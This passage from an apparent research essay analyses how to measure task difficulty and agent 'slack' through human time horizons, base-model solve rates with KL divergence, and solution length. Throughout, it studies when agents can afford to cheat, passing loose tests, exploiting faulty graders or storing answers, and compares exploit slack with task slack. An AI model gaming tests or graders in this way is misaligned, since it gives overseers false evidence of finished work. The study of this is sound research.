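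Even the measured times come from few people. Baseliners made 558 attempts at the original suite's longer tasks and succeeded in 286, about three successes per timed task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to test how much uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction. With an error of that size, a reported horizon of 4 hours could be anything from about 1 hour 45 minutes to more than 9 hours.

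Much of that error cancels when we calculate slack. If METR's baseliners all took 2.3 times as long as they should, every *t* and every *h* would be too long by that factor, because METR estimates the horizon from the same times, and *h*/*t* would stay the same. The error matters when capacity and difficulty are based on times from different groups of people, for example when a company compares METR's horizon for a model with the time its own engineers take on a task.

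Errors that grow with the length of the task do not cancel out. METR leaves failed attempts out of the average, so someone who gives up after six hours has no effect on the recorded time, even though the failure suggests that the task is long. People failed 49% of their attempts at the longer tasks but only 5% at tasks of 30 seconds or less. Ignoring failures therefore probably shortens the recorded times of long tasks more than those of short ones, which compresses the scale. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, or about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings. Rein mentioned survival analysis as a possible remedy, a method from medicine that would treat the abandoned attempt as a completion time known only to exceed six hours, but thought it would need more attempts per task than METR has.

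METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR, and warned that it could change how fast horizons appear to grow. Every variation that ErnestScribbler did test changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon.

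### Baseliners without context

METR's baseliners start each task without knowing the code, its history or the habits of the people who wrote it, whereas most professional work depends on such knowledge. METR says that its times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert with that knowledge needs, and that a "2-hour task" means two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to fix a small set of issues in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense if agents, like the contractors, start without context.

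This difference can turn an estimate of positive slack into a negative one. Suppose a maintainer says a repair takes one hour, and a manager gives it to an agent with a 4-hour horizon. The agent seems to have two doublings of slack. But a contractor would need between 5 and 18 hours for the same repair, so on the scale METR used to measure the horizon, the agent's slack is between −0.3 and −2.2 doublings. The manager would conclude that the agent had spare capacity to find flaws in the tests, when it was unlikely to complete the repair.

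The choice of people can even change the apparent speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each bug fix would take an engineer who knew the project. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on those estimates, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's main suite. They suggest that the annotators may have underestimated contractors' times by more on the easy tasks than on the hard ones. If so, the estimates made the range of task lengths look wider than it was, so the time horizon appeared to grow faster.

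### Why use the logarithm of time

Completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Psychologists often model them with an equation much like the Rasch model:

log<sub>2</sub>(time) = difficulty − ability + random variation

Time then grows exponentially with difficulty, since each extra unit doubles it, and each extra unit of ability halves it. Suppose two people attempt two tasks, and ignore the random variation:

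| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Person B | 2 hours | 8 hours |

Person A is one unit more able than person B and works twice as fast on both tasks. The time each task takes depends on who attempts it, so METR would report different times and horizons if it hired only people like person A. But on a logarithmic scale, the gap between the tasks is the same for both people, because task 2 is two doublings longer than task 1 for each of them. In raw hours, the gap is 3 hours for person A and 6 for person B.

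For AI, this implies that exponential growth in time horizons may be steady, linear growth in ability. Cotra puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. On the logarithmic scale, that is a gain of about 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 doublings from GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds, to Claude Opus 4.5. If ability were instead proportional to hours, that one release would, oddly, have been a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

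The model's testable claim is that one person is faster than another by the same factor on every task. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers casts doubt on this, since the factor ranged from 5 to 18. Knowing the code evidently saves more time on some repairs than on others, so a single number for ability isn't enough. Equal steps in difficulty for people also need not be equal steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30.

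One argument for taking hours at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can take over 8-hour tasks may be worth about twice as much per task as one limited to 4-hour tasks. METR chose human time partly because people can relate it directly to real work. The feeling that a leading expert can't be a thousand times more able than a beginner might be misleading, because it may compress large differences in ability as our eyes and ears compress large differences in brightness and loudness. But the economic argument supports hours as a measure of an agent's value, and even for that purpose METR warns against reading too much into them. Its tasks are well specified and automatically graded, and an 8-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job.

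The logarithmic scale can also account for cheating if we calculate slack on the exploit separately from slack on the task. Suppose one agent has a 40-hour horizon and a 20-hour task, another has a 4-hour horizon and a 15-minute task, and an exploit would take a person five hours. The first agent has one doubling of slack on its task and the second has four, but the first is much more likely to manage the exploit, where it has three doublings of slack and the second has −0.3. Subtracting task length from horizon also favors the first agent, which has 20 hours to spare while the second has less than 4. Subtraction appears to work better only because it brings in the agent's total capacity, which the exploit slack already includes.

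### Tasks that take people a week

Within a year, METR's original tasks were too easy to measure new models well. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks that raised the number taking people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. That was still too few to measure the next models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a width of more than three and a half doublings, and in May METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

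When an agent passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends more on details of the statistical fit. METR (2026) found an error in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. Correcting it reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Better results can also lower the estimate. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the shortest tasks to successes reduces its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

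METR released its next update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite contains more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues set difficulty both by timing people and by estimating how long they would take. Timing people takes so many hours that some reliance on estimates is hard to avoid. The human attempts behind the original suite took 2,529 hours in total. If people succeed in half their attempts, three successes on a single 40-hour task would take about 240 hours of work, nearly a tenth of that total.

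*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, and the Time Horizon 1.1 data gave about four months, according to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has more than five doublings of slack on a 1-hour bug fix. At the current rate, the best models gain more than three doublings of slack a year on any fixed task of this kind, which multiplies the ratio of capacity to difficulty by about ten.

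A model with a long horizon can still lack slack on some tasks that take a person less time. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either task might take a person as long as a programming task that the same models complete reliably, and the two would then count as equally difficult when measured by human time.

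## Difficulty measured by how often the base model already succeeds

The base-model solve rate *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed before further training or search. It measures how hard the task is for one particular model, whereas human time gives a task the same difficulty for every model. The base model is whatever model the training or search starts from, even if it has already had some training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) gives three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts.

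### Solve rates and repeated attempts

A low solve rate matters less when a system can try many times and keep an attempt that works. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For independent attempts at a single task,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A problem with a solve rate of 0.5% has a pass@100 of 39%.

In practice we have only an estimate of *p*, and putting that estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* successes and calculate

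pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five miss it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler formula would give 41%. For a benchmark, researchers average the result over all its tasks.

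Both formulas need independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using *n* for the number of test cases run on one program, because those are not separate attempts. Attempts are also not independent if the agent reads notes from its previous try.

Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If every problem had a solve rate of 28.8%, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Many must have had solve rates of around 1% or less, which can't be seen from the single-attempt score.

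### The distance to certain success

The main merit of the solve rate is that its logarithm measures how far a model has to change before it always succeeds. Let π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) be the probability that the base model produces solution *y*, and let π be a policy that always succeeds. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*))

This is the logarithm of the ratio between each solution's probabilities under the two policies, averaged over the solutions that the new policy produces.

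Now take the base policy conditioned on success, π\*. It never produces the base model's failures, and it makes every success 1/*p* times as likely as before, so that the probabilities still add up to one. For every successful solution, π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) = *p* × π\*(*y*). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) = KL(π ‖ π\*) − ln *p*

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when π is π\*. So any policy that always succeeds is at least −ln *p* away from the base model, and π\* is exactly that far away.

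Suppose a base model writes eight programs equally often and two of them work. The policy conditioned on success writes each working program half the time, four times as often as before, so its KL divergence from the base model is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A policy that always writes the same working program makes it eight times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this result and extend it to policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a model's rewarded attempts more likely. Under their conditions, it converges to the closest policy that always succeeds, among those the model can represent. One condition is that the model can also represent any blend of two policies it can represent, which need not hold for a neural network. In a small image-classification experiment where they could calculate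 the closest solution, supervised training on that solution preserved earlier skills better than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning gets near the minimum distance but does not reach it.

The difficulty of a task is then −ln *p* nats. Capacity is the KL budget *K*, the largest divergence that the training or search can produce, and

slack = *K* − (−ln *p*) = *K* + ln *p*

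A solve rate of 10% corresponds to a difficulty of 2.3 nats, and a solve rate of 0.1% to 6.9 nats. With a budget of 5 nats, slack is 2.7 nats on the first task and −1.9 nats on the second. Each halving of the solve rate adds 0.69 nats, or one bit, and doubles the average number of attempts before the first success. The definition requires no human experts or other models, and it applies to any task with a pass or fail result.

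### Partial success and best-of-*n* sampling

Most training and search stops short of certain success. The cheapest way to succeed with probability *q* is to keep the base model's mix of solutions among the successes, keep its mix among the failures, and change only how often each group occurs. This costs

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For a task with a solve rate of 0.1%, the costs are:

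| Chance of success after training or search | Smallest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 63% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 5.9 |
| 99% | 6.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 |

Zero slack therefore means here that the budget is just enough for certain success if none of it is used for anything else, whereas under item response theory or human time it means a 50% chance of success. On this task, a 50% chance needs only 2.8 nats, which corresponds to a slack of −4.1.

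The simplest kind of search is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* attempts and returns the one with the highest score. If the grader only passes or fails attempts and ties are broken at random, best-of-*n* achieves its success rate with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model. On a task where the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-1,000 succeeds 63% of the time, with a divergence of 3.7 nats. Reaching 99% takes about 4,600 attempts.

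Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of best-of-*n* as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 attempts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when scores rarely tie and no single output is common. In the paper's counterexample, a model produces two outputs equally often and one of them is right. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

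For repeated sampling, capacity is easier to measure as ln *n*. Slack is then ln *n* + ln *p*, and for rare successes the chance that the search succeeds is about 1 − exp(−e<sup>slack</sup>). That is 31% at a slack of −1, 63% at 0 and 93% at 1. The search is about as likely to succeed with a thousand attempts at a one-in-a-thousand task as with a million at a one-in-a-million task. A step of one nat therefore has the same effect at any level of difficulty, at least for this kind of search.

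### Agreement with item response theory on hard tasks

Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of the base model's success are θ − *b*, its ability minus the task's difficulty. It follows that −ln *p* = ln(1 + e<sup>*b* − θ</sup>), which is almost equal to *b* − θ when the task is hard:

| Solve rate *p* | −ln *p* (nats) | *b* − θ (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 90% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
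| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 |

On hard tasks, the two scales differ only in their zero point, which the solve-rate scale ties to the base model's ability. On easy tasks, they also differ in spacing. For example, solve rates of 90% and 99% are 2.4 logits apart but only 0.1 nats apart, because training can change little at either rate. The solve rate is therefore poor at separating easy tasks, where a model has the most slack.

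The link goes further if we measure capacity by optimization pressure instead of KL divergence. Take the objective that Marklund and colleagues study, λ times the expected reward minus the KL divergence. For a pass-or-fail reward, the general solution that Beirami and colleagues give makes every success e<sup>λ</sup> times as likely relative to every failure. The new log-odds of success are

θ + λ − *b*

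so optimization pressure acts like extra ability in a Rasch model. A pressure of 6.9 raises a solve rate of 0.1% to 50%. This assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for each task separately, whereas real training changes one set of weights for all tasks at once.

### Errors in the measured solve rate

When a model fails all *k* attempts, we learn only that its solve rate is probably below about 3/*k*, since at that rate the chance of *k* failures in a row is 5%. After 256 failures, the difficulty is probably above 4.4 nats, but it could be 5 or 50. Confirming a solve rate near 0.1% takes thousands of attempts. If each agent run uses 100,000 input tokens, as Krsteski and Meyer assume, 3,000 runs would use 300 million input tokens on a single task.

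A base model that fails a problem in a few attempts may still be able to solve it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, drawing eight answers to each problem. In 448 cases, only the trained model succeeded. With further sampling, the base models solved 244 of them (54%).

Using few attempts per problem also makes the scale coarse. *CircuitLens* (2026) made four attempts at each of 16,478 problems (65,912 generations), so only five measured solve rates were possible. A problem with a true solve rate of 5% has a 17% chance of exactly one success in four attempts, and a problem with a true rate of 60% has a 15% chance. With one success each, both would get a measured difficulty of 1.4 nats, although their true difficulties are 3.0 and 0.5 nats.

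Guessing limits how hard a question can appear. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so no such question can appear harder than 1.4 nats. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which raises the limit to 6.9 nats. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind base models' rare successes to see whether they were lucky. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The models could therefore solve most of these problems. But one valid solution doesn't show how many of the other correct answers were guesses, so the true solve rates may be lower than the measured ones.

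Exploits that get past a faulty grader are a more serious problem, as they are for item response theory. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used a language model to review coding tasks that had passed the usual check, in which the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference solution. The reviewer rejected 30.0% of these tasks because their tests were too loose.

Suppose a base model solves a task honestly in 1 attempt in 1,000 and passes the tests by cheating in another 3. The measured solve rate is 0.4%, so the task's difficulty appears to be 5.5 nats, although the difficulty of solving it honestly is 6.9. The policy closest to the base model that always passes keeps the base model's mix of passing attempts, so it cheats 75% of the time. If researchers sort the passing attempts by hand, they can measure both difficulties on the same scale, which gives 5.8 nats for the exploit and 6.9 for the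 task. Exploit slack is then 1.1 nats larger than task slack for any KL budget.

Real training may not preserve that mix. Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam with a length penalty, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Such a penalty would favor an exploit shorter than the honest solution. Reflection also used a language model to flag apparent cheating among the attempts that passed on software and terminal tasks, and gave the flagged attempts no credit.

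The solve rate also depends on how researchers run the model. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, where outputs are more varied. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so part of the measured difficulty was learning the format. Reflection found tasks that looked hard only because the agent could not reach a website or because of strict memory limits.

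Finally, a success rate measures difficulty only for the model that was tested. On the same 50 synthetic agentic tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports success rates of 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62% for GPT-5. Averaging success rates over many models, as BRIDGE's baseline does, makes the measure less dependent on any one model, but the average no longer measures how far a particular policy has to move.

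### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

For slack, the budget matters as much as the difficulty. The best evidence that KL divergence measures the amount of optimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for true human preferences, trained other reward models to imitate its judgments, and then optimized language models against the imitations. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the true reward rose, peaked and fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

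- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization eats into it. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

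But reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. A budget of 10 nats therefore represents more capacity in a best-of-*n* search than in a reinforcement learning run.

KL divergence measures every change in a model's output, including changes in tone or length that don't help solve the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with small KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Even small changes in output add up over a long answer. A shift of 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens.

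Numerical noise alone can use up a budget. When Reflection trained Beam, the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them gave slightly different probabilities for the same weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a difference of 0.000087 nats per token. Over a 100,000-token attempt, that would add up to 8.7 nats, enough in principle to turn a one-in-a-thousand success into a certainty.

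The budget is an upper limit on useful change. We can estimate the useful part from the solve rates before and after training. If a run moves the policy by 30 nats on a task and raises its solve rate from 0.1% to 50%, the smallest change that could produce the same improvement is 2.8 nats, so the other 27 were not needed for it.

A larger KL divergence does not always mean more exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three worthless outputs that a model produces equally often, one of which a faulty grader rewards. A policy change of 0.28 nats cuts the rewarded output's share from 33% to 15%, while a different change of only 0.013 nats raises it to 40%. The KL divergence does limit how much exploitation can increase. If the grader's errors span a range of *M*, the average gap between the measured and the true reward can change by at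 most *M* × √(KL/2).

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

The base model's solve rate is most useful as a measure of difficulty if training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing pass@*k* before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

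*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses invented solve rates to show how training can raise average pass@1 but lower average pass@20. In its example, a base model solves three problems at rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, and training changes these to 0.1%, 70% and 90%. Average pass@1 rises from 13% to 53%, but average pass@20 falls from 84% to 67%. Training makes the second and third problems much easier but raises the difficulty of the first from 3.0 to 6.9 nats.

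Later results are more mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training did extend what models could solve on a type of logic puzzle they had probably seen less of before. On AIME problems, the curves crossed for a model with 7 billion parameters but not for one with 32 billion. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the trained models kept a small lead after the further sampling. They again solved 162 problems that their base models still failed, while the reverse happened on 70, a net gain of about five problems for each pair of models.

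Wahi points out that a language model normally gives some probability to every finite text, so training rarely makes an impossible task possible. The practical issue is how small the probability is. A task that the base model would solve once in a billion attempts has a difficulty of 20.7 nats, which nobody could measure by sampling. Training on other tasks may still make such a task solvable in practice. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before its reinforcement learning included any search tasks. The solve rate measures how much a policy has to change, but training can make some large changes easily and fail to make some small ones.

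### Solve rates in training pipelines

Developers already measure solve rates on a large scale to choose training problems. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and rewards each attempt relative to the group's average. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A group of eight attempts has mixed results 99% of the time when the solve rate is 50%, 34% of the time when it is 5%, and 0.8% of the time when it is 0.1%. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes the parallel with item response theory, where questions that everybody passes or everybody fails are just as uninformative.

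*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that stayed at zero reward for 156 steps because the base model never succeeded at the task. The same setup began to improve once the developers gave it an easier task to start from.

Pipelines differ in how they filter tasks by difficulty. Reflection started with several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly one million of the hardest and best. For terminal tasks, it discarded any that a strong model failed in all of a fixed number of attempts, accepting that some of these might have been solvable. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) first removes problems that a weaker model solves too often, then those that the model in training never solves or solves too often. To save money, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) has another model answer each web research question 32 times from memory and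 keeps the questions with a success rate below 30%. That rate measures difficulty for a different model without a search tool, so it could differ greatly from the solve rate of the agent in training.

The gains from filtering are real but modest. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on problems from three bands of starting solve rate:

| Training problems | Number of examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
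|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Solve rate 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Solve rate 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Solve rate 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The middle band did best on two of the three tests and worst on the third. The hardest band had less than half as many examples, so its weaker results may be due to the amount of data rather than the difficulty. These scores also don't show whether easier training problems encourage cheating.

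*SWE-Master* (2026) tested filtering in supervised training, where a model learns from successful attempts at software problems. Dropping the problems that were always or never solved raised the share of issues the model resolved from 54.2% to 57.8%. The never-solved problems had no successful attempts to train on anyway, so the improvement must have come from dropping the ones that were always solved.

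Filtering also limits what researchers can learn about slack from training data. Problems with solve rates between 20% and 50% have difficulties between 0.7 and 1.6 nats, so a study of the relation between slack and cheating on these problems alone would have less than one nat of variation in difficulty.

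## Difficulty measured by the length of the solution

Researchers use "length" for at least four quantities:

| Length of what | Usual unit | When researchers can know it |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest correct solution | Bits or lines of code | Before any attempt, but usually only as an upper limit |
| The actions an agent takes | Tool calls or moves | After an attempt |
| The reasoning a model writes | Tokens | After an attempt |
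| The problem text | Words or tokens | Before any attempt |

A bug with a one-line fix might have a two-page report and take an agent sixty tool calls and 40,000 reasoning tokens. The number of tool calls and reasoning tokens depends partly on the agent, while the length of the shortest solution depends only on the task and the language the solution is written in. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, but the length of any correct solution is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

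As with human time, we can define capacity as the solution length at which a system succeeds half the time. Slack in actions or tokens is then a ratio. Bits of program length are already logarithmic, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so slack in bits is a difference.

### Levin complexity

Leonid Levin described a search in 1973 that runs all possible programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a solution of *L* bits that runs for *t* steps after about 2<sup>*L*</sup> × *t* steps in total. The logarithm of this is

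*L* + log<sub>2</sub> *t*

and its smallest value over all solutions is the task's Levin complexity. A 20-bit program that runs for a thousand steps scores about 30 bits, and so does a 10-bit program that runs for a million. The search needs about a billion steps to find either.

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, used this idea to define a task's difficulty as the smallest value of *L* + log<sub>2</sub> *t* among all programs whose average score reaches a chosen threshold. In one example, which researchers have also given to dolphins and sea lions, the solver sees two panels of dots and must pick the one with fewer. A program that checks 100 random points on each panel and picks the lighter panel is right 87% of the time, without counting the dots. This program would pass at the 80% threshold that many animal studies accept. A threshold of 95% would probably require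 a longer program that counts the dots.

The dots vary in size so that darkness is a poor guide to their number, but judging the number by darkness still passes at a threshold of 80%. The formula therefore gives the difficulty of this exploit rather than the intended task. As with solve rates, researchers would have to measure the two separately.

The length of an answer can also be misleading. Hernández-Orallo points out that 6/3 and 1252/626 have the same answer, 2. If a test contained only these two divisions, the shortest passing program would print 2. A program that stores answers grows with every new test, while a program that divides stays the same length. If each stored answer takes 50 bits and the program that divides takes 2,000, storing answers is shorter for fewer than 40 tests. Comparing these lengths gives a rough idea of how hard the task and the exploit are relative to each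 other before any agent has tried either. The comparison covers only exploits that store answers, since deleting the tests takes the same short command however many there are. Length may also overstate how hard it is to find the answer-storing exploit, since writing a lookup table like the 2,900-line one in *SpecBench* is mostly repetition.

### From program length to solve rate

Suppose a solver writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, so that it produces a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If the shortest solution has *L* bits, the solve rate *p* is at least 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, and the difficulty −log<sub>2</sub> *p* is at most *L* bits. Other solutions can lower the difficulty. If one solution has 10 bits and twelve others have 12 bits, the solve rate is 1/1,024 + 12/4,096 = 1/256, so the difficulty is 8 bits rather than 10.

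In the 2026 sequence test *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo calls token count a misleading measure of program length. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, every token would count as 17 bits, however predictable it was. The test instead uses code length, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that a language model gives to the text, so a predictable token adds almost nothing to the length.

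With code length, the limit on difficulty also holds for real models. If a solution has a code length of *c* bits under a model, the model writes that solution with probability 2<sup>−*c*</sup> and has a solve rate of at least 2<sup>−*c*</sup>. One worked solution therefore puts an upper limit on the difficulty of a task too hard to measure by sampling. But the limit can be very loose, because the model may be able to write a correct solution in many ways. A 1,000-token solution that averages half a bit per token has a code length of 500 bits, yet the model might solve the task half the time.

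In the sequence test, models continue patterns such as the weekdays in reverse order interleaved with the months. A sequence's difficulty is the code length of the shortest hint that lets a 14-billion-parameter model continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that model generates. Across 51 sequences and 12 other models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success. The hint's code length alone had a correlation of −0.78, so including the token count added almost nothing.

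GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls from two thirds to one third between 129 and 190 bits, so its odds of success fall by a factor of four over 61 bits. In a blind search for a rare solution, two extra bits would have the same effect. The model's curve is flatter because real models search far more selectively, and perhaps also because sequences with the same rating differ in difficulty. A bit on this scale is therefore not interchangeable with a bit on the solve-rate scale. The ratings also depend on the reference model. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family could rate only 32 sequences, and tended to rate them as harder.

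### Short solutions can be hard and long ones easy

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. One problem is to find an exact formula for a number that is approximately 1.77425. The answer might fit on one line, but most leading models score below 10% on the benchmark. Measured in lines of code, such a problem would look easier than a routine web page. Measuring the solution in bits gives a better idea of the difficulty, since a blind search for a 100-bit formula could take 2<sup>100</sup> attempts.

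Long solutions can be easy to find if the solver can check each part separately. Hernández-Orallo compares two searches for a solution made of two parts, *L*₁ and *L*₂ bits long. If the solver learns only whether the whole solution works, it may have to try 2<sup>*L*₁ + *L*₂</sup> combinations. If it can check each part, it needs at most about 2<sup>*L*₁</sup> + 2<sup>*L*₂</sup> attempts. For two 10-bit parts, checking each one separately reduces the maximum from about a million attempts to 2,048.

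If a solution has *n* parts of *L* bits each, the logarithm of the search effort is *nL* with feedback only at the end and *L* + log<sub>2</sub> *n* with feedback on every part. Difficulty therefore grows linearly with length in the first case and logarithmically in the second. Changing a thousand lines may be easy if the compiler reports each mistake, while a one-line fix for a fault that appears once a week may be very hard.

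Padding adds even less difficulty. If an agent has to reproduce a long text it has already seen, the program "copy the text" is short regardless of the text's length. Generated files and boilerplate can make a solution look long in the same way.

### A constant failure rate

Length can also make a task harder because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, doubling the length squares its success rate, which falls from 37% at 100 steps to 13% at 200 steps.

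Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data, measuring length by human time. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, then

*P* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Suppose the half-life is one hour. On a 15-minute task, a quarter of the half-life, the agent succeeds with probability 2<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 84%. On a 4-hour task, it has to survive four half-lives in a row, which has a probability of 2<sup>−4</sup>, or 6%.

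Taking logarithms gives −log<sub>2</sub> *P* = *t*/*h*, so each extra half-life adds one bit of difficulty on the solve-rate scale. Difficulty grows linearly with length, whereas METR's fit makes it linear in the logarithm of time. With the slopes of METR's original fits, the two models predict:

| Task length in half-lives | Constant failure rate | METR's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93% | 86–91% |
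| 1/4 | 84% | 75–80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20–25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9–14% |

In both models, success depends only on *h*/*t*, so we can still measure slack as log<sub>2</sub>(*h*/*t*). But the models give different chances of success when slack is negative. An agent two doublings short has a reasonable chance under METR's fit and very little under the constant rate.

Ord found that the constant rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer, and suggested that agents fail long tasks because they have to get every subtask right. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more general curve that amounts to

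*P* = 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

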